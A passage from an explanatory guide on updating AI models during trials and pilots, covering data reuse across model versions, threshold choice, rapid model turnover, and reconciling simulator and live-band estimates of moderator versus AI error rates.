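| Expert grades and confirmed outcomes | Keep, if the standard hasn't changed and the decision couldn't have affected the outcome |
| The old AI's decisions | Replace, by running the new AI on the stored cases |
| The threshold | Choose again, because the same score may now mean something different |
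| Human decisions made with AI advice | Keep only where the new advice is the same and staff trust it about equally |
| Effects on workload and habits | Use as a rough guide until there is a new pilot |

Data from a randomised band are especially worth keeping. The posts that moderators led were chosen at random, so the results from those posts are still a fair sample of the band after the new AI has rescored every post. The analyst only has to regroup the posts by their new scores and keep the original weights.

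Nercessian, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Data reuse enables cost-efficient randomized trials of medical AI models*, apply a similar idea to trials of AI that picks out high-risk patients for extra care. Their design reuses results for patients whom both the old and new models flag, and recruits new patients mainly from those whom only the new model flags. How much this reduces recruitment depends on how much the models agree. Among the 5% of patients that a newer model rated most at risk, an older model had flagged between 2.5% and 64.8%, depending on the pair of models. The lowest figure came from two breast cancer models trained to predict different things. In simulated screening trials, reusing old data cut recruitment by 46.6%.

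For a handover policy, a case counts as unchanged if a human leads it under both versions, or if the AI leads it under both and makes the same decision. But Nercessian and colleagues also assume that clinicians respond to a recommendation the same way whichever model makes it. Chen and Oberst (2025), in *Just Trial Once*, drop that assumption, because people may ignore an alert from a model that has often been wrong. They assume only that a better model doesn't make outcomes worse when its output is the same, so they get a range for the new model's effect instead of a single estimate.

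Such reasoning doesn't help when the new model does something the trial never tried. Suppose a hospital lowers its alert threshold so that an extra 10% of patients trigger an alert. The trial has no data on how those patients fare with an alert, so their survival rate could be anywhere from 0% to 100%, and the range for overall survival is at least 10 percentage points wide. Chen and Oberst recommend trialling several models at once, so that a later model is more likely to match one of them on any given patient.

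They also warn against adopting an update just because it is more accurate. In their simulated example, one new model is right 62.5% of the time and about 48% of patients survive with it, while another is right only 47.5% of the time but about 71% survive. The more accurate model raises alerts for obviously sick patients, who gain little from an alert, perhaps because clinicians are already watching them.

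Models now change quickly compared with the length of a trial. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many benchmarks into a single index. GPT-4 topped it for about a year from March 2023, and no model since has led for much more than three months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the top model has changed 17 times since February 2024, with a median lead of about seven weeks. At that rate, it would change about five times during the platform's eight-month programme and about 27 times during a trial as long as MASAI, which had 20 months of recruitment and two years of follow-up.

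These comparisons exaggerate the problem somewhat, because the index covers language models, not mammogram readers, and nobody has to switch models whenever a competitor takes the lead. A platform can usually keep one version for the two months that a threshold band runs. For a longer pilot, it should ask the supplier in advance how long the version will stay available, and save every input so that it can run the next version on the same cases.

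### When the simulator and the field disagree

A simulator and a band sometimes produce different estimates for the same posts. Suppose the platform also has moderators judge 2,000 stored posts between 0.70 and 0.80 in a simulator. They get 1.5% wrong and the AI gets 5.2% wrong, so the moderators are 3.7 percentage points better, compared with only 1.2 points in the band. The difference of 2.5 points is about 2.3 times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

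Averaging the two results, with more weight on the more precise one, gives an advantage of 3.0 points (2.1 to 4.0). This estimate may be wrong for both settings, even though its interval is the narrowest. Before pooling the results, the platform should work out why they differ. Nercessian and colleagues' checklist for reusing trial data is a good guide. It covers whether the two studies had similar cases, measured outcomes in the same way, made the same change to people's work, and carried it out equally faithfully.

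The platform can quickly narrow this down by comparing the AI's own error rates in the two settings, which should be about equal for the same version of the AI on similar posts. If the AI had got 9% wrong in the simulator and 5.2% in the band, the platform would suspect that the simulator had harder posts or stricter graders. It could then reweight the simulator's posts to match the live mix, or have one group of experts grade samples from both.

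Here the AI got 5.2% wrong both in the simulator and at work, while the moderators got 1.5% wrong in the simulator and 4% at work. The posts and the grading therefore probably don't explain the difference. The moderators may have had more time in the simulator, or taken more care because they knew it was a test. To check the first explanation, the platform can repeat part of the simulator test with the time limits that moderators have at work. If their error rate rises to about 4%, the platform can pool the repeated test with the band.

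If the gap remains, the platform should set the threshold using the band alone, since moderators will be working under live conditions. This assumes the band ran properly. If moderators had taken back many of the AI's posts, for example, the band would have understated their advantage, and the simulator might be more accurate.
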